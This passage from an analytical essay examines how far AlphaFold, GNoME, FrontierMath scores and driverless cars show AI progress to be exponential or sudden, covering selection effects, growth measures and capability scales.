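The training depended on protein structures measured in laboratories. DeepMind's researchers gave the network the sequences of proteins in the PDB, which then held about 170,000 structures, and compared its output with the measured shapes. They adjusted its 93 million internal values, or parameters, to reduce the difference. They also trained it on its most confident predictions for other proteins, which a network could make only after learning from the PDB.

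The 2018 program drew heavily on earlier research, as AlQuraishi (2018) shows in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, so Kurzweil is wrong to describe it as having dispensed with established human knowledge. It relied on co-evolution methods that academic groups had spent about seven years developing. Its developers also borrowed a correction from older ways of estimating a protein's energy and added a traditional formula based on physics. Unlike some of its rivals, the program did not use templates, but its neural network was trained on structures in the PDB.

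The PDB was essential, but most of the improvement between 2018 and 2020 came from a better design rather than more data. Nielsen describes experiments with OpenFold, a near-copy of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers can retrain. Trained on only 1,000 randomly chosen PDB structures, OpenFold performed slightly better than the first AlphaFold. With 10,000, it did about as well as with the full set.

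General-purpose AI systems also depend on this stored knowledge. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. The agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases, their accuracy dropped sharply, and they were barely better than chance at picking their best attempt.

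### Did AlphaFold break the trend?

AlQuraishi compared the first AlphaFold's result with the average improvement per CASP round between 2012 and 2016. He estimated that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 rounds of normal progress, or "roughly two CASPs in one." The runner-up, from Zhang's group, had made almost exactly one round of normal progress. By this measure, DeepMind was less than two years ahead of its competitors.

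AlQuraishi warned against relying heavily on the estimate, because it rests on very few rounds and the difficulty of the targets varies. The estimate also depends on the baseline. Scores on the hardest proteins had barely risen in the ten or so years before 2012. Compared with that decade, AlphaFold's gain would equal many rounds of progress, but so would the academic gain of 2016. He noted that the 2016 improvement was about as large in points and received little press coverage.

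His estimate also gives a rough measure of AlphaFold 2's progress. If the gain of almost 20 points in 2018 equaled 1.8 normal rounds, a normal round was worth about 11 points. By that measure, AlphaFold 2's further gain of 28 points was worth two and a half rounds, or about five years of normal progress in two years.

This probably understates the advance, because the last points are the hardest to gain. AlQuraishi had expected programs to get the overall shape right by about 2022, but he did not expect most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s. AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020, roughly eight years earlier than he had expected. He had also thought that this accuracy might require detailed physics simulations, which AlphaFold 2 does not use.

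Progress in the 2018 round was therefore faster than usual, while AlphaFold 2 was a discontinuity, equal to roughly five to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. That is impressive, but it's tiny compared with the 14,000 years of laboratory work you would infer from the number of structures.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects very powerful AI to arrive suddenly, used AlphaFold 2 in a written debate to argue that an earlier system can contain most of a later one's ideas without having most of its impact (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The first AlphaFold foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining structures. He thought AlphaFold 2's components probably had precedents scattered around the field, and that DeepMind was the only organization able to combine them.

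The evidence supports his point about impact. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis said that predictions needed an average error of less than one ångström to be useful to experimenters. AlphaFold 2's average error was just below that threshold, and its nearest rival's was far above it. Even when accuracy improves steadily, usefulness can jump when accuracy passes such a threshold. In this case, accuracy also rose unusually fast.

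AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AI to become useful more gradually in each field. He argued that sudden jumps are easier where people have spent little money, because nobody has yet tried some of the large improvements. He was discussing programs that play the board game Go, but the argument could also apply to protein structure prediction. He expected companies to invest enormous sums in general AI, which would leave fewer large improvements untried.

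AlQuraishi's account of 2018 gives this explanation some support. Zhang's group had excellent software for folding a chain but used a relatively crude method of predicting contacts. Jinbo Xu's group had better predictions but simpler folding software. The groups worked separately and largely in secret, so neither benefited from the other's strengths. AlQuraishi thought that without AlphaFold, the field might not have seen the benefit of combining them until 2020. He attributed about half of DeepMind's improvement to new ideas and half to engineering, and he doubted that a team with fewer people and computers would have found those ideas.

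Underinvestment explains AlphaFold 2's lead in 2020 less well. By then, DeepMind's competitors had known about the first AlphaFold for two years, and DeepMind had described it in enough detail for many groups to reproduce the results. More than a hundred groups took part in CASP that year, and the best of the others was still far behind. A hundred small groups may not be able to do what one large, well-funded team can, so Christiano could still be partly right. But AlphaFold 2's design was also new, and money alone doesn't guarantee that someone will think of it.

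Whether forecasters expected an advance is another measure of how sudden it was. Matthew Barnett, who studies AI forecasting, looked at Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. From early 2019, its users put the probability of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031 above 80%. Barnett concluded that the breakthrough had not greatly surprised them, although its early date probably had. He also noted that AlphaFold 2 did not technically meet the Metaculus question's strict criteria.

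An 80% chance spread evenly over the twelve years from early 2019 would mean about a 13% chance by the end of 2020. Forecasters with that view would have found AlphaFold 2 surprisingly early but not astonishing. Their forecast does not settle the argument with Yudkowsky, because people can be confident that a breakthrough will happen within twelve years without knowing whether it will come gradually or all at once.

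*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) quotes a comment in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes progress as "stacked sigmoids," a series of S-shaped curves. Each new method improves quickly and then levels off, and progress continues only if another method takes over. This description fits the CASP record better than either a smooth trend or a single leap. Early methods of protein prediction stopped improving around 2002. Co-evolution brought new gains from about 2014, AlphaFold 2 brought single-protein prediction close to the limit in 2020, and gains on complexes followed in 2022. Such a series can look like steady growth if new methods arrive regularly, but here the field waited more than a decade for one and then got several within a few years.

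## What the predicted structures are worth

CASP's assessors scored AlphaFold 2 on fewer than a hundred targets in 2020. The AlphaFold Database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and laboratories have measured very few of these structures. The number of proteins with a measured or predicted structure has grown about 2,100-fold from the roughly 100,000 with a measured one. Knowledge has grown less than that, because some predictions are poor and many of the good ones closely resemble structures that biologists already had.

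### AlphaFold's confidence score

AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The test itself compares a predicted structure with a measured one. For each amino acid, it takes the distances to its neighbors within 15 ångströms and calculates what percentage of them the prediction gets right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. The test score is the average of the four percentages. DeepMind trained AlphaFold to estimate this score for its own predictions, so it can give one even without a measured structure.

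According to Varadi and colleagues, a prediction that scores above 90 is usually accurate enough for detailed work, such as studying the site where a drug might bind. Between 70 and 90, the backbone is generally reliable. Scores between 50 and 70 call for caution, and below 50 the chain often looks like a loose, tangled strand, probably because that part of the protein has no fixed shape. The database still gives coordinates for these parts, so the count of structures includes proteins whose predicted shape means very little.

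pLDDT estimates local accuracy, so it can be high along the whole chain even when AlphaFold puts two correctly folded halves of a protein at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold estimates errors of that kind separately.

When the database expanded in July 2022, EMBL-EBI judged about 35% of the predictions to be highly accurate and another 45% to be good enough for many uses, as Callaway (2022), in *‘The entire protein universe’*, reported. For 214.7 million predictions, that means:

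- highly accurate: 214.7 million × 0.35 ≈ 75 million
- good enough for many uses: 214.7 million × 0.45 ≈ 97 million
- the rest: 214.7 million × 0.20 ≈ 43 million

The first two groups total about 172 million, or 1,700 times the number of proteins with measured structures. The highly accurate group alone is 750 times that number. Counting only that group still leaves between nine and ten of the eleven doublings, so poor predictions explain little of the increase.

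### Checking confident predictions against experiments

Callaway wrote that the highly accurate predictions were as good as experimental structures. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, tested that idea on 102 proteins whose structures laboratories had recently measured with X-rays. An X-ray experiment yields a density map, which shows where the electrons in the crystal are, and researchers then fit the protein's atoms into it. The team recalculated the maps with help from AlphaFold but without the laboratories' finished structures, then checked how well AlphaFold's predictions fitted them. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the laboratories' structures. Any bias from using AlphaFold to calculate the maps should have favored the predictions.

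They also measured the distance between each amino acid's central carbon atom in the prediction and the same atom in the laboratory's structure. Two experiments on the same protein do not match perfectly either, because proteins are flexible and neighboring molecules in a crystal can distort them. The last row of the table therefore compares pairs of measured structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

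| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | Amino acids off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 ångströms | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 ångströms | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 ångströms | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 ångströms | 77% |
| Two experiments compared | 0.3 ångströms | 5% |

Errors grow steadily as the confidence score falls, so the score is informative. But even AlphaFold's most confident positions differ from experimental results about twice as much as two experiments differ from each other. The 10% in the first row is a share of amino acids, not of whole predictions. A largely correct structure can contain a few badly placed stretches.

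Side chains matter a great deal for drug design because they often touch the drug. Among amino acids with a pLDDT of at least 70, the experimental data clearly contradicted 7% of AlphaFold's side chains. The figure was 2% when the team compared two experiments. AlphaFold did no better on the amino acids that the laboratories had singled out in their papers.

The sample is small and unusual. In these proteins, 86% of amino acids had a pLDDT above 90, compared with 36% in all human proteins. Many of the low-scoring human regions probably have no fixed shape, and experiments would often fail to show one too. AlphaFold 2 also does not account for drugs, metal ions and other molecules that can change a protein's shape. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating its predictions as very useful hypotheses and checking important details by experiment. An error of one ångström hardly matters for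 some purposes, such as comparing distantly related proteins.

### How many different shapes?

Most proteins have relatives in other species, and relatives usually have similar shapes. A database that covers about a million species therefore contains the same basic structures many times.

Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2023) sorted the whole database into groups in *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe*. They first grouped proteins by sequence if at least half of their amino acids matched over 90% of their length. This left 52.3 million groups, and they kept the most confident prediction from each. They then grouped these predictions by shape, using a program that translates three-dimensional structures into strings of letters, which computers can compare quickly. That reduced the number of groups to 18.7 million. After removing sequences that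 UniProt labels as fragments, they had 2.30 million groups with at least two members and 13.0 million structures that matched nothing else.

About 1.14 million of the 2.30 million clusters at least partly resembled a structure in the PDB. Laboratories had therefore already found something similar for about half the clusters, and the predictions roughly doubled the number of known shapes:

2.30 million ÷ 1.14 million ≈ 2.0

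This is one doubling, compared with eleven for the number of entries.

The result depends on what counts as a new shape. The increase looks smaller because a partial match to the PDB was enough for a cluster to count as known, and because the 13.0 million unmatched structures were left out. Counting all of those structures as new shapes would raise the factor to about 13, which is still fewer than four doublings, but their average pLDDT is only 59, so many are probably poor predictions.

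The unfamiliar clusters are also small. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues found that 31% of the clusters matched neither a measured structure nor a known protein family, but these held only 4% of the proteins in the database. Even high confidence scores may be less reliable for these structures. When the team searched the highest-scoring ones for pockets where a small molecule could bind, about a third of the pockets took up more than 40% of the protein, a sign that the predicted chain is not compact. They suspect that several of these predictions are wrong despite average confidence scores above 90.

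The CATH catalog offers another way to count shapes. It divides proteins into domains, which are sections that fold more or less independently, and groups the domains by overall arrangement, or fold. *CATH v4.4* (Waman, Bordin and colleagues, 2024) added about 90 million domains from AlphaFold's predictions, which multiplied the number of domain structures by about 180. New experimental structures raised the number of folds from 1,349 to 1,599, and the predictions raised it another 30%, to 2,078. The curators regard the predicted folds as hypothetical until an experiment confirms them.

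The increase is small partly because people check new folds by hand. The 479 folds came from a list of 13,860 candidates, and the curators had not yet classified the rest. If every candidate were a separate new fold, the predictions would have multiplied the number of folds by almost ten. That is unlikely, because several candidates may share a fold and some may be errors.

Some of the new finds are real. *Uncovering new families and folds in the natural protein universe* describes a new protein shape, the β-flower, and a new family of bacterial toxins and antitoxins that the researchers confirmed in the laboratory.

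Counting shapes also understates what the database is worth. Someone who studies a wheat protein wants that protein's structure, because a distant relative with the same fold may bind quite different molecules. A large collection lets biologists find related proteins that sequence searches miss. Barrio-Hernandez and colleagues found a gut bacterium protein shaped like AIM2, a human immune protein that detects foreign DNA. A sequence search had found no bacterial match. This suggests that part of our immune system may have evolved from a much older way of sensing DNA.

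### The 2026 release of protein complexes

When EMBL-EBI and its partners added 1.7 million predicted complexes in March 2026, they excluded doubtful predictions before announcing a total.

In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues predicted structures for 23.4 million pairs of identical proteins and 7.6 million pairs of different ones. For the identical pairs, they gave the program two copies of each protein without knowing whether the copies bind in a cell. The program produces a structure either way, so the team needed a score to separate real pairs from false ones.

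They tested several scores on 1,968 proteins that experiments had shown in pairs and 2,211 shown singly. With the score and threshold they chose, 86% of the predictions that passed were real pairs, and about two-thirds of all real pairs passed. Nearly half of the test proteins formed pairs, so in a collection where real pairs are rarer, a larger share of the predictions that pass will be false.

The team also required an average pLDDT of at least 70 and few collisions between atoms. About 7% of the identical pairs met all the conditions. Many of the proteins in the other 93% probably never form such pairs, so their exclusion doesn't mean that AlphaFold failed on them. Fewer than 1% of the pairs of different proteins passed, and the team held these back because the conditions seemed to favor pairs whose members were alike. According to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold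 database*, the partners planned to offer another 18 million lower-confidence pairs of identical proteins as a separate download.

In 2022 DeepMind included predictions at every level of confidence. If the partners had done that again, they could have announced about 31 million new structures, almost 18 times the 1.75 million they did announce. Han and colleagues also grouped the complexes that passed, including some 57,000 pairs of different proteins, into about 225,000 clusters. The project's total therefore depends on whether one counts every prediction, only those that passed, or clusters.

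### Effects on laboratory work

If predictions could fully replace experiments, laboratories should have started solving fewer structures, or at least different ones. Hill and Stein looked for this change in 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited between 2017 and early 2024. They left out near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins. They found that the overall rate had barely changed. For over 60% of the structures near the end of the period, researchers had collected their data after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects. Laboratories also had not moved in large numbers to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, since the average pLDDT of the proteins they solved fell by only about one point.

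AlphaFold changed how crystallographers work. They usually begin with the structure of a similar protein and adjust it until it fits their X-ray data. Before AlphaFold, they used this method for just under half of the proteins that had no similar measured structure. Afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, when laboratories used this method on proteins without a close measured relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time. The review *AlphaFold two years on* mentions difficult cases in which every starting structure from the PDB had failed and a prediction succeeded.

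The number of structures determined by experiment may have stayed steady because predictions help with only one step. Laboratories still have to make, purify and crystallize the protein. Hill and Stein also warn that the steady rate does not prove that all the experiments are still worth doing, because structural biologists may prefer to continue the work they trained for.

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the policy research group Innovation Growth Lab, seems at first to contradict this. It used citations to identify researchers whose work built on AlphaFold 2, directly or through other papers, and matched them with others who had similar careers beforehand. Those who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures, and their structures tended to be less like those already known, but they published only 2.5% more papers.

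Both studies could be right if productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold sooner, or if its users gained while other laboratories produced less. But if AlphaFold had caused a 45% increase at a large share of laboratories, the total should have risen noticeably, so at least part of the difference probably reflects which laboratories chose to use it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that matching cannot rule this out, and that citing AlphaFold is an imperfect sign of using it. Google DeepMind supported their study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions.

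### Effects on other biological research

Most people who use protein structures do not work them out themselves. Hill and Stein describe how Andrea Pauli's laboratory used AlphaFold to study how a zebrafish egg recognizes sperm. Its prediction for Tmem81, a little-known sperm protein, helped the researchers propose that Tmem81 joins two other proteins to form a complex that binds to the egg. Their later experiments supported the idea.

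To find out how common such effects are, Hill and Stein followed about 547,000 proteins in the expert-reviewed part of UniProt from 2017 to 2024. About 8% had a measured structure before AlphaFold's release, so the predictions told biologists little new about their shapes. The other 92% gained a structure for the first time. Hill and Stein used difference-in-differences to compare how the number of papers changed in the two groups. This method assumes that without AlphaFold the number would have changed by the same percentage in both groups, as it roughly had before 2021. AlphaFold's average confidence was almost identical for both groups, so better predictions for one of them cannot explain the result.

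After 2021, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how one counts papers that discuss several proteins. By 2024 the difference had reached 35% to 40%. Papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the idea that it caused the increase. When Hill and Stein used a much broader definition of a solved protein, the average effect shrank to between 7% and 17%.

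These percentages measure a shift toward neglected proteins, not the total amount of research. Scientists may have done additional work, or they may have moved from familiar proteins to unfamiliar ones. Hill and Stein's estimates imply that the number of recorded papers per protein fell after 2021, by about 39% for solved proteins and 26% for unsolved ones, so the unsolved proteins gained only relative to the solved ones. The numbers probably fell because UniProt's curators take a long time to add new papers.

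### Effects on medicine

Kurzweil expects more protein structures to lead to better medicine, but there is little evidence of this so far. Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, so Hill and Stein looked at an early stage, testing whether small molecules bind to a protein. Using ChEMBL, a public database of such tests, they found no detectable shift in testing toward proteins that had lacked a structure.

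Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. It is a 2% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. That range includes an effect as large as the average one on basic research. ChEMBL would also miss the many tests that drug companies keep secret.

Hill and Stein suggest that a structure alone is not enough to start a drug project. Researchers first need to know what the protein does and how it contributes to a disease, and they know much less about proteins whose structures had not been solved. By 2024, papers on the role of these proteins in disease had increased sharply compared with papers on solved proteins. If this research identifies good targets, drug projects could follow, but they would still have to go through clinical trials, which AlphaFold does not shorten.

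Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold as to cite other structural biology papers. However, researchers who built on AlphaFold did not receive detectably more clinical citations for their work as a whole. Patents were more likely to cite AlphaFold-related research, but they were also more likely to cite research related to other recent advances in the field. Citations show that people who develop treatments are reading this research, but it will take much longer to learn whether patients benefit.

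### How much each quantity grew

The first five rows of the table compare collections with and without AlphaFold's predictions, and the last two describe research activity.

| What one counts | Growth factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Structures of any quality | about 2,100 | 11.1 |
| Structures good enough for many uses | about 1,700 | 10.7 |
| Highly accurate structures | about 750 | 9.6 |
| Clusters of similar shapes | about 2 | 1.0 |
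| Folds in CATH | about 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Structures laboratories add per year, 2020 to 2025 | 1.12 | 0.2 |
| Papers on previously unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones | 1.16 to 1.25 on average, up to 1.4 by 2024 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The number of predicted structures grew most, because a computer can increase it on its own. The number of known shapes grew much less, because evolution reuses shapes and laboratories had already found most of the common ones. Research activity grew least, since it also depends on people, experiments and money.

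The effect on basic research grew between 2022 and 2024, and even a small effect can grow exponentially if it compounds. But there are only three yearly values, all from after a one-time release of data, and the effect may level off once biologists have followed up the most promising predictions.

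## How much a few cases can show

Even if AlphaFold's growth had been exponential by every measure, it would still be only one program, and people cite it because it did so well. They rarely illustrate the pace of AI with RNA structure prediction, where deep learning had brought no comparable advance by 2024. Because of this selection effect, someone who hears mainly about successes can't tell from them how common success is.

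### Finding a leap and predicting one

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Imagine that researchers apply AI to 100 separate fields for a decade. If AI is advancing slowly, each field has a 2% chance of a leap like AlphaFold's in that time. If AI is advancing fast, the chance is 5%. The probability of at least one leap somewhere is

slow: 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

fast: 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%

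We were very likely to find a leap whether or not progress is fast, so finding one is only weak evidence that it is. Finding one is 1.15 times as likely if progress is fast as if it is not. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now give fast progress a probability of 53%.

A leap is stronger evidence if someone named the field in advance. The probability of a leap in that field is 5% if progress is fast and 2% if it isn't, so the evidence favors fast progress by 2.5 to 1. The same person should then raise their probability of fast progress from 50% to 71%. The table also includes two cases in which someone checks all 100 fields and counts the leaps.

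| What someone observes | Probability if slow | Probability if fast | The evidence favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one leap somewhere | 87% | 99% | fast, by 1.15 to 1 |
| A leap in a field named in advance | 2% | 5% | fast, by 2.5 to 1 |
| Exactly one leap in all 100 fields | 27% | 3% | slow, by about 9 to 1 |
| Exactly five leaps in all 100 fields | 4% | 18% | fast, by about 5 to 1 |

A single leap can therefore be weak evidence for fast progress or fairly strong evidence against it, depending on how thoroughly someone has looked at other fields. People who mention only AlphaFold usually haven't looked at other fields, so the first row applies to them.

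Protein folding was a famous problem long before AlphaFold, and in 2019 forecasters were already estimating the chance of a breakthrough, so in that sense people had named it in advance. But they had also named many other problems, and a fair test would have to include all of them.

### How often technologies leap

Real frequencies are hard to find. The most thorough attempt is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group kept expanding until 2020. Its researchers collected inventions that might have caused sudden jumps, chose ways to measure progress in each area, and gathered historical data. They then worked out how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record was. In their own example, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800:

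200 units ÷ 2 units per year = 100 years of progress

Since five years have passed, the invention arrived 95 years early. The researchers called a jump of more than ten years moderate and one of more than a hundred years large. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

Researchers at AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused large, clear jumps. These included the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first two transatlantic telegraph cables. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. AI Impacts warns that its researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general.

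On average, a trend had about one large, clear break per thousand years. If 100 technologies each had breaks at that rate, the chance of at least one break in any decade would be 63%. The true figure is probably lower because of how the researchers chose the trends, but even rare leaps are easy to find when people can search many technologies.

The size of a leap also depends heavily on what one measures. AlphaFold 2's accuracy arrived about eight years earlier than one expert had expected, just short of even a moderate jump by this standard. But the number of predicted structures was 14,000 years ahead of laboratory work, twice the jump AI Impacts found for the explosive power of nuclear weapons per unit of weight.

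What a case shows also depends on the curve it is compared with. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the Great Eastern, a British steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with a linear or exponential trend in warship size, it was around 400 years early. But warships had been growing superexponentially, and compared with that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early.

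Some leaps result from steady progress that the chosen measure missed. Aircraft became faster year by year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic, so they did not affect the record for the fastest crossing. When one had the range in 1919, it was already about four times as fast as the best ocean liner.

An advance's fame is also a poor guide to whether it caused a jump in progress. Penicillin caused no jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis. The study's two AI trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, had no such jump either, although the image data covered only a few years.

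A leap is by definition a departure from earlier growth, so if that growth was exponential, the leap can't be evidence for it. It may be the start of a faster exponential. Grace found that the rate of growth changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, after a discovery in 1987, the record temperature for superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.4 before.

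Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a leap is a reason to expect more rapid progress, at least for a while. But progress sometimes stalls after a leap. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a hundred years, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. We need measurements from after a leap to know whether rapid progress continued or stalled.

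### Counting crystals

In November 2023, Google DeepMind made an announcement much like AlphaFold's about crystals, which are the basis of computer chips, batteries and solar panels. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a program that searches for stable crystals, meaning those that would not release energy by breaking down into other known crystals.

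GNoME creates candidate crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network estimates their energy. A slower physics calculation checks the best candidates, and the results become training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of checked candidates that passed rose from under 6% to over 80%.

The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with the crystals already known. When the researchers also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 were still stable. This raised the number of known stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000, or about three doublings.

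Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, called the 2.2 million crystals "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They do not show the calculation, but earlier computer searches had added 28,000 stable crystals in a decade, and at that rate 2.2 million would take 786 years. However, those 28,000 had passed the stricter test, which 381,000 of the 2.2 million also passed. At the same rate, finding 381,000 would take about 136 years.

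In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, realistic and useful. They picked ten entries at random from GNoME's list of stable structures and found a close match for every one in a database of crystals that laboratories had already measured. Ten is a small sample, but if fewer than 74% of all entries had such a match, the chance of finding ten out of ten would be below 5%. About 11% of the entries contained highly radioactive elements, some of which, such as actinium, are so scarce that the compounds could hardly have a practical use.

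Many of the matches have the same cause. The physics calculation applies to crystals at absolute zero and gives each element its own fixed positions. But at the temperatures where chemists make crystals, similar elements usually mix at random. A structure that looks new in the calculation may therefore turn out to be a known disordered crystal.

In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025), Jakob, Walsh and colleagues trained a program to recognize compounds that are likely to mix in this way. It was right about 90% of the time on measured crystals that were not in its training data, and it classified 80% to 84% of GNoME's structures as probably disordered. They stress that this estimate is uncertain because GNoME's compounds differ considerably from those used in training. They also consider such databases very valuable, since an ordered prediction can help researchers estimate the properties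 of the real material.

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead developers, acknowledged in an interview with Nature that many of the structures would probably be disordered. He said the program's main purpose was to point researchers to compounds worth investigating. By the time of the announcement, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. That is only 0.2% of the 381,000, but laboratories may not have tried to make most of the rest.

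As with proteins, computing greatly increased the number of candidate materials, but the number people can use depends on chemists making and testing them.

### A mathematics test that AI outgrew

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a better case, because its creators set the test before anyone knew how AI would do. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, launched this set of 50 research-level mathematics problems in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

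Several measurements fall in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the record later rose from 19% to 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%.

Part of the remaining rise came from repairs to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven. If correct solutions to the faulty problems earned no credit, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 62% on the original test. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the revision raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly similar. The jump from 38% to 97.6% therefore overstates how much AI improved in those months.

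OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI originally kept private, along with their solutions. The results don't suggest that this access gave its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

The final score surprised forecasters. In the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders at one point gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 and thought 60% to 80% was the most likely range. The corrected problems may explain some of the surprise, but the score is still good evidence that AI improved at mathematics faster than informed people expected.

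A test score isn't evidence of exponential growth, since it cannot go above 100%. Epoch AI has moved on to harder problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, with a budget of $300 per problem. Solving even two is impressive, but the same model scores 97.6% on another test, so a percentage shows little about AI's ability unless one knows how hard the problems are.

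How models compare also depends on the subject tested. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Judging both models by mathematics alone would give the wrong idea of which is better at programming.

### Driverless cars

People who think AI progress is slow often cite driverless vehicles. In 2004 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and none got further than eight miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. The longest distance completed had doubled about four times in a year and a half, and anyone extrapolating exponentially from those two results would have expected driverless trips across the United States by 2008.

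Google began its driverless car project in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, did not open a service without safety drivers to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. By spring 2025 Waymo was giving about 250,000 paid rides a week, but only in a few cities.

Distance was the wrong measure to extrapolate, because a car has to cope with almost every unusual situation it meets, and its makers have to show that it does. A biologist, by contrast, can ignore a poor AlphaFold prediction. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Injury crashes are much more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles. In Waymo's published analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

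Driverless cars are as much a selected example as AlphaFold. In the hypothetical decade above, about 95 of the 100 fields would have no leap even if AI were advancing fast, so a critic could always find a disappointing field.

### What cases can prove

One verified success is enough to prove that AI can do a task, no matter who chose the case or why. AlphaFold 2, for example, proved that a program can predict most protein structures accurately without simulating the physics in detail.

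Many leaps in unrelated fields are also much better evidence than one. Neural networks have brought large advances in fields as different as proteins, crystals and research mathematics, which suggests that the methods are broadly useful. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other fields people have tried and whether the leaps are independent. If all five leaps followed from cheaper computation, for instance, they would be weaker evidence than the table implies.

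Even then, breadth would not establish a growth rate. If AI brought five leaps every decade, the total would grow linearly. To infer exponential growth from leaps, one would need to date them, compare their sizes and show that their frequency rises by a constant factor in each decade.

### Tests for any case

Anyone who meets a striking example of AI progress, or of its absence, can ask five questions:

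- Who chose the example, and did they choose it before they knew the result? If they chose it afterwards, it helps to know which other examples they could have picked and how those turned out.
- What does the number count? GNoME's total could be 2.2 million, 381,000 or 736, depending on whether one counts candidates, stable predictions or crystals that other laboratories had made.
- Is there a ceiling? A test score stops at 100% even if AI keeps improving.
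- How many measurements are there, all in the same unit and from the same test? The popular AlphaFold comparison has only two, and they count different things. FrontierMath has more, but the problems changed partway through.
- What happened next? The AlphaFold Database grew explosively for a year and then slowed almost to a stop. For a leap that happened last month, nobody can answer this question yet.

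## How AI capability is put on a scale

To find a growth rate for general AI systems, researchers need many measurements in the same unit, on a scale with no upper limit. Percentage scores on a fixed test stop at 100%, so even a score of 5% can double only four times.

Scores also have a floor. Two systems that both score 0% may differ greatly in ability if the test has no questions easy enough to separate them. Even in the middle of the range, equal gains in score may not reflect equal gains in ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of two people who get 6 and 4 out of 10 on a mathematics test. The first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say 50% better.

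A claim that something has doubled only makes sense on a scale with equal steps and a true zero. Celsius has equal steps, but its zero is just the freezing point of water. Warming from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68, an increase of 36%. Time has a true zero, so two hours are twice as long as one in any unit. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses human working time as its scale.

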